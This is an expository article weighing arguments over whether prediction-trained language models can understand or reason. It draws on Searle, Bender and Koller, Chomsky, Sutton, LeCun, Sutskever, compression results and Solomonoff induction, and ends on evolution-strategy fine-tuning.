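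The shared readout brings the local updates closer to the true gradient. Yin and colleagues measured the cosine between the two in a smaller model, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. The cosine was 0.52 with a separate readout for each module and 0.70 with the shared one. As with Weight Mirror, the local method improved when it approximated backpropagation more closely, although Yin and colleagues note that this alignment doesn't explain all of the improvement.

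### Optical and analogue hardware

Researchers are interested in these rules partly because some hardware is poorly suited to backpropagation. An optical processor computes as light passes through it, which could save a lot of energy, but the intermediate states required for a backward pass are hard to measure. A rule that requires only the final error avoids much of this problem.

Researchers at the University of Tokyo and NTT, a Japanese telecommunications company, reported a system of this kind in 2026. According to The New Indian Express, they used a version of direct feedback alignment that skips most of the intermediate measurements, and tested it in simulations and on an optical computer. The system performed about as well as more complex networks with much less computation, but the researchers have not yet tried it on large language models.

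Filipovich and colleagues' results suggest that an optical device that only speeds up the learning signal won't be enough for transformers, since their most generous assumption already treated that signal as requiring no compute. The hardware would also have to make the forward run much more efficient. If it did, a less accurate learning rule might be worth using. Al Mubasher and Awad point out that today's chips suit the large, regular calculations of backpropagation and run sparse local updates inefficiently, so some of the gap may be due to the hardware.

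### Forecasts of a different paradigm

A few well-known writers on AI risk go further and expect human-level AI to come from an algorithm that nobody has found yet. Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who studies the brain, makes this case in his 2025 essay *Foom & Doom*. He thinks that the cortex, the folded outer part of the brain, runs one roughly uniform learning algorithm that starts from random connections, and that this algorithm explains most of human intelligence. He argues that it must be fairly simple because it has to fit in the genome, yet people with the same brain design went on to invent farming, science and rockets. He concludes that there is a very different and much more powerful kind of learning algorithm still to be discovered. He guesses that human-level AI based on it would need about as much hardware as one gaming graphics card, even for training.

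Some of Byrnes's readers doubted that the cortex is so different from existing networks. It may also be building a large predictive model, and researchers might not recognise a familiar algorithm in brain tissue. If Lillicrap and colleagues are right that the brain approximates gradients, an AI that copied its algorithm would do so too. Byrnes could then be right about a new paradigm even if it still relied on gradients.

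Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about advanced AI for over two decades, expressed a similar doubt in late 2021 in a written conversation with the AI researcher Richard Ngo. He granted that GPT-3, the leading language model of the time, was some evidence for the view that scaling would work. But he didn't believe that a GPT-type model with 300 trillion parameters and 10 trillion training samples would match a human. He said he had specific ideas for reaching general intelligence that weren't "just scaling up Stack More Layers". His doubt was about scaling one architecture, and it leaves open how his preferred system would learn.

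One objection is that neither forecast comes with a working algorithm. Neuroscience is an old field and AI has attracted enormous investment, so if a far better method were within reach, somebody would probably have found it. Byrnes concedes that such sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies with so much money at stake, but replies that they do happen, citing wheeled suitcases, Bitcoin and arguably the nuclear chain reaction. The suitcase is a weak comparison because luggage design did not have thousands of well-funded researchers working on it. His better reply is that the cortex already runs some algorithm with these abilities, even if nobody can write it down.

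The objection therefore weakens claims about timing more than claims about possibility. One of Byrnes's critics pointed out that a human lifetime's worth of computation, which he estimated at about 3 × 10²³ operations, now costs about $200,000, so researchers can afford to experiment with brain-sized training runs. He thought this was a good reason to take a new paradigm seriously, but that such considerations alone shouldn't put the chance of success within ten years above about 25%.

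Yudkowsky replied that he had a reason not to name an algorithm. If his theory of how to build general intelligence were correct, publishing it would bring the danger closer, and if it were wrong, an argument based on it would be worthless. Withholding any such theory is consistent with his fears about AI, but it also prevents anyone else from checking whether he has one or whether it works.

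## The case that a statistical prediction machine is not intelligent

Gradient descent could be the best way to train a large network even if text prediction is the wrong task to train it for. Critics of language models mostly object to text prediction. They argue that a text predictor can't learn what words mean, that it explains nothing, that it has no goals, or that its architecture is unsuited to intelligence.

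Some of the critics' claims are that a predictor will fail at some task, and tests can refute these. Other claims are about understanding, and these could be true even if the predictor passed every test. Several critics make both kinds of claim in one argument, so a good test result may refute only part of it.

### Searle's Chinese room

The best-known argument about understanding is the Chinese room, which the philosopher John Searle published in 1980. In this thought experiment, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room full of Chinese books. People outside pass him questions in Chinese, and he follows rules to find and copy out symbols in reply. His answers are as good as a Chinese speaker's, but he understands none of them. Searle concluded that manipulating symbols by rules isn't enough for understanding.

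The argument assumes the answers are perfect, so better answers from a model can't refute it. It also applies to any computer program, whether or not it learned by prediction, so even if the argument is sound, it gives no reason to prefer another kind of AI program to a language model. The usual reply is that the man is only one part of the system, and the whole room might understand Chinese even though he doesn't. Searle answered that the man could memorise the books and the rules and still understand nothing. It is hard to see what experiment could settle this.

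Alan Turing proposed a way around such questions in 1950. In his test, a judge exchanges written messages with a machine and tries to tell it from a person. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, agrees with Turing that whether people take a machine to be intelligent matters more than what intelligence "really is". The test's result depends on the judge, since a model may pass in a friendly chat with an ordinary user and fail when an expert probes it for weaknesses. Rapaport thinks language models may well not be intelligent, but he points out that nobody has a generally accepted proof that any essential part of cognition, except possibly conscious experience, is beyond computers.

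### Whether text can teach meaning

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a system trained only to predict text can't learn meaning, even in principle. They call the marks or sounds of a language its form. They define meaning as the relation between a form and what a speaker intends to communicate with it, and understanding as working out that intent from the form. The intent is about something outside language, such as a window the speaker wants open, but the training text contains only forms.

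Bender and Koller's main illustration is a thought experiment about an octopus. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is good at finding statistical patterns and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

The octopus copes with small talk. Then A describes a catapult for coconuts and asks for suggestions. The octopus doesn't know what "coconut" or "rope" refers to, so it answers "Cool idea, great job!", as B often did after similar messages. Finally a bear chases A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon from them. The octopus has no idea what A means and can't help. GPT-2 replied "You're not going to get away with this!" when Bender and Koller gave it a similar plea.

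The story includes a claim about performance, that a sensitive enough test will expose any system trained only on form. Bender and Koller say that more text wouldn't help, because people always have new things to say and the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many replies. This step is weak because a system that generalises doesn't need a stored reply for every message. The octopus has also heard only two people chatting, while a language model's training text can include survival guides and accounts of bear attacks, so the model might give good advice about bears and sticks without ever having seen either. The claim about understanding is harder to refute, since Bender and Koller can answer that the advice is useful only because A knows what the words refer to.

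They make the same point with the programming language Java. In their example, a model trains on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub but never sees what any program does when it runs. They say it would be absurd to expect this model to execute a program. But they concede that the code includes unit tests, which state what output a piece of code should give for a particular input, and that a learner could conceivably get the meaning of Java from those. They think a developer would first have to equip the learner to recognise and interpret the tests. That may not be necessary, because unit tests are text like any other, and a model can predict them better by working out what the code does.

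The slogan for this argument, "stochastic parrots", comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* by Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021). "Stochastic" means random. They describe a language model as "a system for haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms", guided by probabilities and without any reference to meaning. They argue that the output seems coherent because people automatically imagine a speaker with beliefs and intentions behind any text in a language they know.

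They also cite experiments in which models did well on tests of understanding only by exploiting accidental cues. Bender and Koller describe one in which BERT, an early language model from Google, did surprisingly well at judging arguments. When researchers added negated versions of the test items, so that particular words no longer predicted the answer, BERT's score fell to chance. The result is strong evidence about how BERT handled that test, but it shows little about later models.

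*Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!* (Kempt and Lavie, 2026) argues that the parrot metaphor suited early language models but doesn't suit models trained to reason step by step. These models use the text they have just written to find errors and try another approach, whereas a parrot learns nothing from what it says. Kempt and Lavie still consider such reasoning brittle, because the models lack common sense and a connection to the world. Their argument is philosophical, and they present no new measurements.

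*Meaning without reference in large language models* (Piantadosi and Hill, 2022) questions the assumption that words get their meaning from objects. There is no object to point to for "justice". A postage stamp could be made of glass or exist only online, because what makes it a stamp is its relation to payment, letters and delivery. On this view, a word's meaning depends largely on how its concept relates to other concepts, and text carries information about those relations because people used their concepts to write it. The octopus doesn't know what a coconut looks like, but it could still mean something by the word, just as people meant something by "water" before they knew that water was H₂O.

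Piantadosi and Hill point out that the logical symbol AND means "and" only because of how it combines with other symbols. Suppose a learner sees an unknown symbol ∘ in four equations: a∘a = a, a∘b = b, b∘a = b and b∘b = b. These rule out most interpretations, but they fit both "and", if a is true and b is false, and "or", if a is false and b is true. Further relations might decide between the two, such as people acting on statements marked a and ignoring those marked b. People disagree about whether reading descriptions of such actions is enough, or whether the learner has to perceive or do something itself.

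Another reply is that people can refer to things they have never encountered. Someone can talk about the Andromeda galaxy without having seen it, because they belong to a community that uses the name. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports an argument by Mandelkern and Linzen that models trained on that community's texts may be able to refer to things in much the same way. In a 2022 survey of specialists in language processing, about half agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial sense.

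Even if Bender and Koller are right, their conclusion covers only systems trained purely on form. They accept that images or records of interaction could teach meaning to the extent that they reveal what speakers intend. Many current models learn from images as well as text, and some learn from the results of actions. The argument therefore doesn't show that a system trained to predict can't understand.

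### Whether a predictor can explain anything

The linguist Noam Chomsky and two colleagues argue in *The False Promise of ChatGPT* (Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull, 2023) that intelligence requires explanation and that prediction is not enough. Their example is a falling apple. "The apple will fall if I open my hand" is a prediction. An explanation adds that any such object would fall and that the apple wouldn't have fallen without gravity, so it covers what could not happen as well as what will.

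Linguists in Chomsky's tradition think that children are born with a universal grammar, which limits the languages they can learn and lets them learn one from little data. An "impossible" language breaks those limits, for example by placing a word by counting positions in the sentence, regardless of its structure. Chomsky and colleagues say that language models learn possible and impossible languages "with equal facility". If so, a model's success with English can't explain why human languages have the form they do, because the model would have learned an impossible language just as well.

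This would be a serious objection to language models as theories of the human mind, but a much weaker one to their intelligence, because being able to learn more languages doesn't make a learner less intelligent. Chomsky and colleagues also object that machine learning systems can learn both that the earth is flat and that it is round, but people have believed each of these too.

Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024) tested the claim about languages in *Mission* by training small GPT-2 models from scratch on altered versions of English text, with five runs on each version. Some versions shuffled the words of each sentence, and others reversed all or part of it. In the subtlest version, a marker for singular or plural came four words after the verb, so that "They clean P his very messy bookshelf" became "They clean his very messy bookshelf P".

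The models learned ordinary English best, as measured by perplexity on new sentences. The gap was large for most of the shuffles, smaller for reversal and, in the paper's words, "quite minimal" for the late marker. A more sensitive test measured only how well the models predicted the marker itself. They did better when it was in its natural position, but they also learned the counting rule to some extent. Kallini and colleagues suspect that GPT-2 learns natural languages better because related words in them tend to be close together.

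The most difficult language in the experiment is weak evidence against Chomsky, because the words in each sentence were shuffled at random. Ten different words can come in about 3.6 million orders, so shuffling can add as much as 15.1 to the lowest possible loss for a ten-word sentence, or 1.5 per word, however good the learner is. A reversible rule adds nothing to this minimum, because each altered sentence corresponds to exactly one original. The reversible languages are therefore a fairer test, and some of them gave the smallest gaps. *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025) similarly objects that the languages that are hard for models to learn are simply more complex or more random.

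Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, repeated the experiment with GPT-2 in nine languages, including Finnish, Hebrew and Russian. They made 54 comparisons between a real language and an impossible version of it. The real language was easier to learn in 28 of them, about as many as expected by chance. Swapping neighbouring words made eight of the nine languages harder to learn, but full reversal did so for only two. Ziv and colleagues divided text into tokens differently from Kallini and colleagues and changed some training settings, and they acknowledge that such choices could produce the opposite results.

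Both studies used a small model from 2019. *Scaling Makes It Possible* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested larger models. The table shows how much higher perplexity was on each altered version of English than on the matching ordinary version, for the smallest and largest models in one family, Alibaba's Qwen2.5.

| Change to English | 0.5 billion parameters | 14 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
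| A new random shuffle for every sentence | 33.6% | 39.3% |
| The same shuffle for all sentences of a given length | 21.8% | 17.0% |
| Even-numbered tokens first, then odd-numbered ones | 13.3% | 10.1% |
| Reversed order after a marker | 5.5% | 2.9% |
| Verb marker four words late | 2.2% | 1.2% |

The gaps for reversible rules shrink with scale, which supports Chomsky's description of the models. But these models had already learned ordinary language in pretraining, and Jia and colleagues only fine-tuned them on the altered text. A model pretrained on English may only have to learn to unscramble it. The results are therefore weak evidence about which languages a large model could easily learn from scratch.

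The evidence about people is also mixed. Chemla and Nefdt (2024), in *No Such Thing as a General Learner*, describe a 1993 experiment in which Christopher, a man with an exceptional gift for languages, tried to learn an invented language called Epun. Neither he nor the control groups could learn the rules that ignored sentence structure. But *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), which shares authors with the Kallini study, cites a 2003 experiment in which people learned an impossible version of Italian about as quickly and accurately as real Italian. The paper recommends asking which impossible languages are easy or hard for models to learn, and what this reveals about the models' inductive biases.

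"With equal facility" is therefore too strong as a general claim about language models, though it is nearly true for some rules. The outcome depends on how developers divide the text into tokens, the size of the model and probably its architecture. These results don't settle whether models can explain things. Chomsky and colleagues give one example that anyone can check, suggesting that a model may misinterpret "John is too stubborn to talk to" as meaning that John won't talk to anyone. A correct answer would refute that prediction, but they could still say that the model had no explanation of the grammar.

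### Whether a predictor has goals

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argued in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that a language model learns to imitate what people say and has no goal in the world outside the text. An animal acts, sees what happens and adjusts, whereas a model that trains on recorded text gets no feedback on whether saying something would have worked.

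Suppose that in a chess position, 70% of the players on record chose a move that wins 30% of the time, and the other 30% chose a move that wins 60% of the time. A model with the lowest possible cross-entropy loss gives the moves probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. If it samples its move from those probabilities, it wins 39% of the time. A player who wanted to win would always choose the better move and win 60% of the time.

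Reinforcement learning addresses much of this complaint, but the type of score matters. In one method that Kempt and Lavie describe, the score comes from a second network trained to predict people's preferences, so the score still reflects what people like to read. If a program checks the model's answers instead, the model gets feedback on whether it succeeded.

Sutton's point about learning from experience still applies once a model is in use. Even if the model makes the same mistake with a thousand users, its parameters don't change until developers train it again.

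It is also debatable whether a reward gives a system goals or intentions of its own. Piantadosi and Hill think large language models probably do some implicit planning even without reward training, but they present this as a judgment, not a result. Bender, Gebru and colleagues say that one way to recognise communicative intent is to ask whether the system, or the organisation running it, is accountable for the truth of what it says. By that test, a higher reward is not evidence of intent, because it wouldn't make either of them accountable.

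If Sutton is right, pretraining on text can't by itself produce an intelligent agent. This isn't an argument against gradient descent, since Sutton helped develop policy-gradient methods, which adjust a system's parameters in the direction that raises its expected reward.

### Whether the architecture is wrong

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued since the 1990s that neural networks generalise badly beyond their training data unless their designers build in a way to apply rules to any input. One of his early examples was a network trained to copy binary numbers using only even numbers, which end in 0. Given 1111, a person who has seen the pattern copies it, but the network tends to answer 1110.

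Gradient descent explains the mistake. In a simple network with a separate weight for each pair of input and output digits, it changes each weight in proportion to that weight's input. The last input digit is always 0 in training, so its weights never change. The last output also learns to be 0 every time. A network that used one shared weight for copying every digit would learn the rule from the other positions and copy 1111 correctly. Both networks use the same optimiser and training data, so the difference comes from the architecture.

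Marcus favours hybrid systems that combine neural networks with explicit symbols, rules and models of the world. His criticism is mainly about performance, so tests can refute it for a particular system. But an assistant that runs a calculator or writes and executes a program is a kind of hybrid, so its success could support Marcus's view as easily as refute it.

Yann LeCun, who helped develop the neural networks that recognise images, has long argued that language models won't reach human-level intelligence. He thinks they learn too little about the physical world from text, can't plan properly, and accumulate errors as they write one token after another. In a 2022 paper he proposed a different design, the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA).

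A JEPA predicts in representation space. An encoder network turns what the system has observed into a list of numbers, and an encoder does the same for the part the system has to predict, such as the next moments of a video. Another network, the predictor, predicts the second list from the first, and the loss measures the distance between the predicted list and the actual one. The encoder can leave out details that nobody could predict, such as the movement of every leaf on a tree, and keep useful information, such as the direction of a car.

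This solves a problem that is worse for video than for text. If a car may turn left or right, a model that has to produce one picture with the smallest average squared error will blur the two together. A language model can give "left" and "right" a probability of 0.5 each, because it chooses from a fixed list of tokens. A video model can't list every possible picture in the same way, since even a 100 by 100 pixel image with 256 shades of grey has more than 10^24,000 versions. LeCun's argument against predicting raw pixels is therefore stronger than the same argument against predicting words.

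If a JEPA's encoder gives every input the same list of numbers, the predictor is always right and the loss is zero, but the system has learned nothing. Designers have to prevent this with extra terms in the loss or restrictions on how the encoder changes.

Researchers at Meta, where LeCun was chief AI scientist, used gradient descent to train versions of this design on images and video. LeCun's alternative is therefore also a prediction machine trained by gradient descent. If his argument is sound, it counts against predicting tokens rather than against learning by prediction in general.

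## The case that good prediction requires intelligence

Supporters of language models reply that the critics underrate the task. Predicting the next word fairly well is easy, but predicting it very well may require knowing what the text is about, following its argument and sometimes solving the problem it describes. If so, an objective that sounds trivial could require almost any mental ability.

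### The last page of a detective story

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and then its chief scientist, gave a well-known version of this argument in a public conversation with Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company NVIDIA. In the transcript, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), he imagines a detective novel with a complicated plot. On the last page, the detective gathers everyone and is about to name the criminal. The next word is the name, and a reader has to work out who did it to predict that word reliably.

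Geoffrey Hinton made the same argument against the phrase "glorified autocomplete". He said, "If you want to be really good, you have to understand what's being said," and added that this was the only way.

In *AI and humanity's long conversation*, the mathematician Geordie Williamson (2026) gives the example of a proof in a geometry textbook that breaks off just before the name of a point. Someone who knows only what proofs look like can guess that the next symbol will stand for a point, but someone who knows some geometry and has read the previous page can be almost certain which point it will be. Williamson concludes that a system that is very good at next-token prediction "necessarily has some sort of understanding".

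A good predictor has to generalise, because it can't do well just by looking up what usually comes next. Even a three-word phrase can be new. Williamson reports that Google found no page with the words "tickled an echidna".

As further evidence, Sutskever cited a small recurrent network that OpenAI trained, before the transformer existed, to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. One of its units came to track whether the review was favourable. He also pointed out that models trained only on text represent red as more similar to orange than to blue. These examples show that a predictor can learn useful facts that nobody labelled for it, but learning them is much easier than solving a murder mystery.

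The statistician Andrew Gelman disputed Hinton's claim that predicting well requires understanding in *I disagree with Geoff Hinton regarding "glorified autocomplete"* (2023). He says that in research meetings he often answers by loose association, which helps his colleagues even though he understands their problem only shallowly. At other times he has to stop and reason carefully, which feels to him like a different activity. One of Gelman's readers objected that Hinton had assumed understanding is the only way to predict well. The reader added that someone could just as easily assume that ChatGPT doesn't understand and conclude, from how well it predicts, that there must be another way.

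Hinton could answer that association works for the easy parts of a conversation but fails where Gelman has to stop and think, so a really good predictor would need both association and thinking. That is a fair reply about a really good predictor, but it doesn't establish how good a particular model is at the hard parts.

### Prediction as compression

The argument also has a mathematical version, which starts from data compression. A program that predicts text well can store it in less space by giving short codes to likely continuations and longer codes to unlikely ones.

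The standard technique, arithmetic coding, represents a text as an interval between 0 and 1. The model from earlier gave "all" a probability of 0.44 after "So long and thanks for", so "all" can have the interval from 0 to 0.44. It then gave "the" a probability of 0.77, so "all the" can have the first 77% of that interval, from 0 to about 0.34. The binary digits 00 stand for the numbers from 0 to 0.25, which all lie inside this smaller interval. A receiver who runs the same model and knows to expect two words can therefore recover "all the" from two bits, compared with the 56 bits that ordinary text storage would use.

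Encoding a text that a language model gives probability p takes about −log₂ p bits, which is the model's total cross-entropy loss on the text, measured in bits. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues point out in *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023) that training a language model to lower its loss is therefore the same as training it to compress.

They tested language models as compressors on a gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, patches of photographs and recorded speech. The table gives the compressed size as a percentage of the original. The conventional programs compressed whole files, while the language model compressed pieces of 2,048 bytes, which put it at a disadvantage.

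| Compressor | Wikipedia | Photographs | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| gzip, a general-purpose program | 32.3% | 70.7% | 36.4% |
| PNG, designed for images | 42.9% | 58.5% | 32.2% |
| FLAC, designed for audio | 89.5% | 61.9% | 30.9% |
| Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters | 8.9% | 53.4% | 23.1% |

Chinchilla, a larger model from DeepMind, did better still, with 43.4% on photographs and 16.4% on speech. Developers had trained both models mainly on text, so much of what they learned about predicting carried over to other data. This is good evidence of generalisation, though neighbouring pixels tend to be similar, and exploiting that similarity doesn't take much intelligence.

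These figures exclude the model's size. At two bytes per parameter, Llama 2 is 14 gigabytes, so the compressed Wikipedia text and the model together are 14 times as large as the original text. Delétang and colleagues mention another method, in which the receiver trains an identical network while decoding, so the total includes the training program instead of the model.

*Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) traces the old idea that compression is connected with intelligence through a 1999 proposal to use text compression as an intelligence test and the Hutter Prize, a 2006 competition to compress Wikipedia. But gzip also compresses text, and Delétang and colleagues show that any compressor can be turned into a predictor. So if compression is a sign of intelligence, it must be a matter of degree.

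### Solomonoff induction

Ray Solomonoff described the theoretical limit of prediction in 1964. His method, now called Solomonoff induction, considers every predictor that anyone could write as a computer program. Each program starts with a weight of 2^(−n), where n is its length in bits, so each extra bit halves the weight. The method predicts using the weighted average of the programs' predictions. After each symbol, it multiplies each program's weight by the probability the program gave to that symbol.

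Rathmanner and Hutter's *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) connects the method with two old principles. Epicurus recommended keeping every explanation that fits the evidence, and Occam's razor favours the simplest.

Four programs with made-up lengths are enough for an example. The sequence to predict is 0101010101, and so on forever.

| Program | Length in bits | Starting weight |
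|---|---|---|
| Toss a fair coin | 3 | 1/8 |
| Repeat 0 | 4 | 1/16 |
| Repeat 01 | 5 | 1/32 |
| Repeat 01 four times, then 1 forever | 10 | 1/1,024 |

After rescaling the weights to add up to 1, the mixture gives the correct symbol these probabilities:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct symbol | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Probability | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.996 |

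The second symbol eliminates "repeat 0". Each symbol halves the coin's weight, while the weight of "repeat 01" stays the same. The dip at the ninth symbol comes from the fourth program, which has been right until then and now predicts a 1. The dip is small because that program started with a low weight.

The mixture's total loss over the infinite sequence is about 2.8 bits. A predictor that gave each symbol a probability of one half would lose one bit on every symbol.

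This works for any sequence that a program can predict. The mixture S contains every program q as one term, so the probability it gives to a text x is at least q's own probability times q's starting weight. Taking logarithms gives

total loss of S ≤ total loss of q + length of q in bits

The length of q stays the same however long the text is, so the penalty per symbol shrinks towards zero. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives a similar limit on wrong guesses. If a program of n bits generates the sequence, Solomonoff induction makes at most about 1.4n errors, or about seven for a 5-bit program. The mixture of four programs makes one error, at the second symbol.

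When the source is partly random, no method can avoid errors, but the predicted probabilities still approach the true ones. According to *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, the length of the shortest program that computes the true probabilities limits their total squared difference from the predicted ones.

The same inequality applies to language models. Llama 3.1 405B takes up about 6.5 trillion bits, and its developers trained it on about 15 trillion tokens. On a text of that length, Solomonoff induction would average at most about 0.43 bits per token more loss than the trained Llama, even though it would start with no knowledge of any language.

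The bound is tighter still for a program that starts with random parameters and trains a network by gradient descent as it reads, because such a program might be only a megabyte long. Solomonoff induction, which does not itself use gradient descent, would then do at most half a millionth of a bit per token worse than that network did while learning.

### No ceiling for predictors in general

If some program can answer a set of questions, a predictor can answer them too, by running the program and assigning a probability of 1 to each token of its answer. Being a prediction machine therefore doesn't limit a system to less than what computers can do. Any lower limit on a real system has to come from its architecture, which may be unable to run the right program; its data, which may not distinguish that program from a worse one; or its compute, which may run out before training finds the program.

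This argument answers the objection that language models can't reason because they only predict. It doesn't show that any existing model reasons well, since n-gram models also only predict, and nobody expects them to work out who committed a murder.

The theory also does not show that good prediction always leads to good decisions. In the chess example from the discussion of Sutton, the ideal predictor copies the players' preference for the worse move. The theory is only about performance, so Searle could accept all of it and still deny that the machine understands anything.

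### The job and the mechanism

Scott Alexander joined the debate over The Argument's column in 2026 with *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He argues that critics confuse the process that shaped a system with what the system does inside. For example, evolution selected people for survival and reproduction, but someone doing a maths problem is thinking about maths.

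Alexander adds that, according to the theory of predictive coding, human brains also learn largely by predicting their next sensory input. For example, knowing that tigers pounce lets someone who meets a tiger predict what will happen. In his view, next-token prediction shapes a language model in much the same way, and critics who call the model a mere predictor should say the same about people.

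His main example is a study of how Claude predicts where a line of text will break. Researchers at Anthropic found that the model tracks its position in the line using curves in a six-dimensional space, and rotates the curves to compare that position with the length of the line. The task is pure next-token prediction, but the model performs it with a geometric calculation that is very different from a table of word frequencies.

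The argument is convincing but limited. An objective doesn't determine the mechanism that satisfies it, so the objective alone can't show whether a model is shallow or deep. An n-gram model has the same objective, and it contains only a table of frequencies. The line-break study shows one sophisticated mechanism for a narrow task. The comparison with brains is less secure than the rest of the argument, because predictive coding is still a theory of the brain, and Alexander calls the analogy close but not exact.

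Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, distinguishes the training objective from the deployed system. Lin accepts that models are next-token predictors but says this does not fully explain what a product can do, because it leaves out post-training and any tools around the model.

One of Lin's examples is GeneGPT, which gave a language model access to genetics databases. It scored 0.83 on a genomics test, while language models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. Another example is closer to a controlled comparison because it tested the same model, GPT-4, with and without search results in its prompts. Adding the results raised its factual accuracy on a set of questions by between 32.6% and 49.0%.

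These results support Lin's advice to describe the whole system when making claims about ability. They give little support to Hinton's argument, because the improvement came from the databases and the search engine.

Lin also separates competence from agency, arguing that current models have a good deal of "functional understanding" (they can use information appropriately across many tasks) but lack humanlike understanding and unified beliefs or intentions. The first claim is testable, but the second depends partly on what counts as a belief, as the argument over Bender and Koller's octopus did.

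### From a perfect predictor to a trained one

No computer can carry out Solomonoff induction. It requires the output of every possible program, but some programs run forever without producing any more output, and no general method can identify them all. Even approximating it by brute force would be hopeless, since there are about 10³⁰ strings of 100 bits to try as programs.

The error bound also depends on the choice of programming language. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) notes that a bad enough choice can make the bound arbitrarily large. In a language where "repeat 01" took a billion bits to write, the bound would allow over a billion mistakes on the sequence above.

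Training a transformer is very different from Solomonoff's procedure. Gradient descent adjusts one predictor within a fixed architecture, and Solomonoff's bound doesn't establish how close the result comes to the ideal. Sutskever and Hinton's argument has a similar gap, because it concerns what a nearly perfect predictor would need, and a trained model may do fairly well with simpler methods.

For example, a model that guesses evenly among six suspects in a detective novel has a loss of ln 6, or 1.79, on the murderer's name. A model that has learned only that the culprit is often a helpful minor character might give the right name a probability of 0.4, which lowers the loss to 0.92 even though the model hasn't followed any clues. A model that solves the case and gives the name a probability of 0.99 has a loss of 0.01. But a model could also achieve a low loss because its training data included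 the novel or a review that gives away the ending. A fair test would need new stories in which the usual shortcuts point to the wrong person.

Average loss can also hide failures on the tokens that matter most. Suppose one token in 10,000 requires reasoning. One model reasons and gives the right token a probability of 0.9, while another guesses and gives it 0.1. If they are equally good at everything else, their average losses differ by only about 0.0002. The guessing model could make up the difference by raising the probability of every other correct token by about 0.02% of its current value, or perhaps by predicting punctuation slightly better.

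In 15 trillion tokens, 1.5 billion would require reasoning, and the reasoning model would save about 600 megabytes in total. Solomonoff induction would therefore come to favour it if its program was less than 600 megabytes longer than the other model's. But gradient descent may find the reasoning mechanism late, or never, if no series of small improvements leads to it.

In practice, average loss is still a useful guide. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* cites a 2024 study in which models that compressed text better also tended to do better on other tasks. That supports Sutskever's claim that better prediction brings more understanding, at least as a trend. But a correlation across models can't show that any one of them has to reason to predict well.

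Sutskever was more cautious about existing models than the detective story suggests. In the conversation with Huang, he called reliability the biggest obstacle to their usefulness and said that their reasoning lagged behind some of their other abilities. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that models were bad at multi-step reasoning unless they could "think out loud". In a later interview with Patel, he said that they "generalize dramatically worse than people".

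The point about thinking out loud also applies to the detective story. A reader can put the book down and think for an hour before guessing the name, but a model that has to give the name as its next token has only one run of the network to work it out, and its architecture determines how much it can compute in that run. Published text often leaves out the reasoning behind a conclusion, so a model that imitates such text closely may learn to state conclusions without deriving them.

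Reinforcement learning deals with part of this problem. If the score depends on whether the final answer is right, the few tokens that decide the answer are no longer outweighed by thousands of easy ones, and the model can write as much working as it needs. But if a model reasons well after such training, that is weaker evidence for Hinton's claim, because the training rewarded correct answers directly.

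## Whether language models can be trained by random perturbation

Researchers have fine-tuned language models with billions of parameters by random perturbation, using only 30 perturbed copies of the model per step. This success is unexpected because, according to the variance formula, even a rough estimate of the gradient takes about two billion runs for a network with a billion parameters. Attempts to train language models from random starting parameters with this method have done much worse.

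### Perturb, score, average, move

An evolution strategy (ES) makes copies of a network, adds different random noise to each copy's parameters, and scores each copy on the task. It then averages the noise, giving more weight to noise that led to high scores, moves the original network's parameters in that direction, and repeats the process.

For example, suppose the program starts with the two-parameter model from the first section, with w = 1 and b = 0. It makes four copies, one for each combination of signs, and scores each copy by the negative of its loss.

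| Change to w | Change to b | Score |
|---|---|---|
| +0.1 | +0.1 | −5.265 |
| +0.1 | −0.1 | −6.205 |
| −0.1 | +0.1 | −6.805 |
| −0.1 | −0.1 | −7.865 |

For w, the program multiplies each score by the sign of the change and takes the average, which is (−5.265 − 6.205 + 6.805 + 7.865)/4 = 0.8. The same calculation for b gives 0.5. Adding these to the parameters gives w = 1.8 and b = 0.5, the same values gradient descent reached with a step size of 0.1.

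The match is exact because the loss is quadratic and the four copies cover every combination of signs. A network with billions of parameters has far too many combinations to test, so the program tests a small random sample and gets a noisy estimate.

ES can also use scores that have no useful slope. Suppose a copy scores 1 if some parameter is above 2 and 0 otherwise, and the parameter is now 1.9. A tiny change to the parameter doesn't change the score, so the slope is zero. But with noise of typical size 0.1, about 16% of the copies land above 2, and all of those moved upwards, so the weighted average moves the parameter up. In effect, ES follows the slope of the average score over the noisy copies, which is smooth even when the score itself jumps.

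### Fine-tuning with 30 copies

Malladi and colleagues brought random perturbation to the fine-tuning of large language models in 2023 with a method called MeZO. Each update tests one random direction and its opposite. The method's main attraction was that it needs only about as much memory as running the model. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) describes the results of MeZO and its successors as comparable to those of ordinary fine-tuning.

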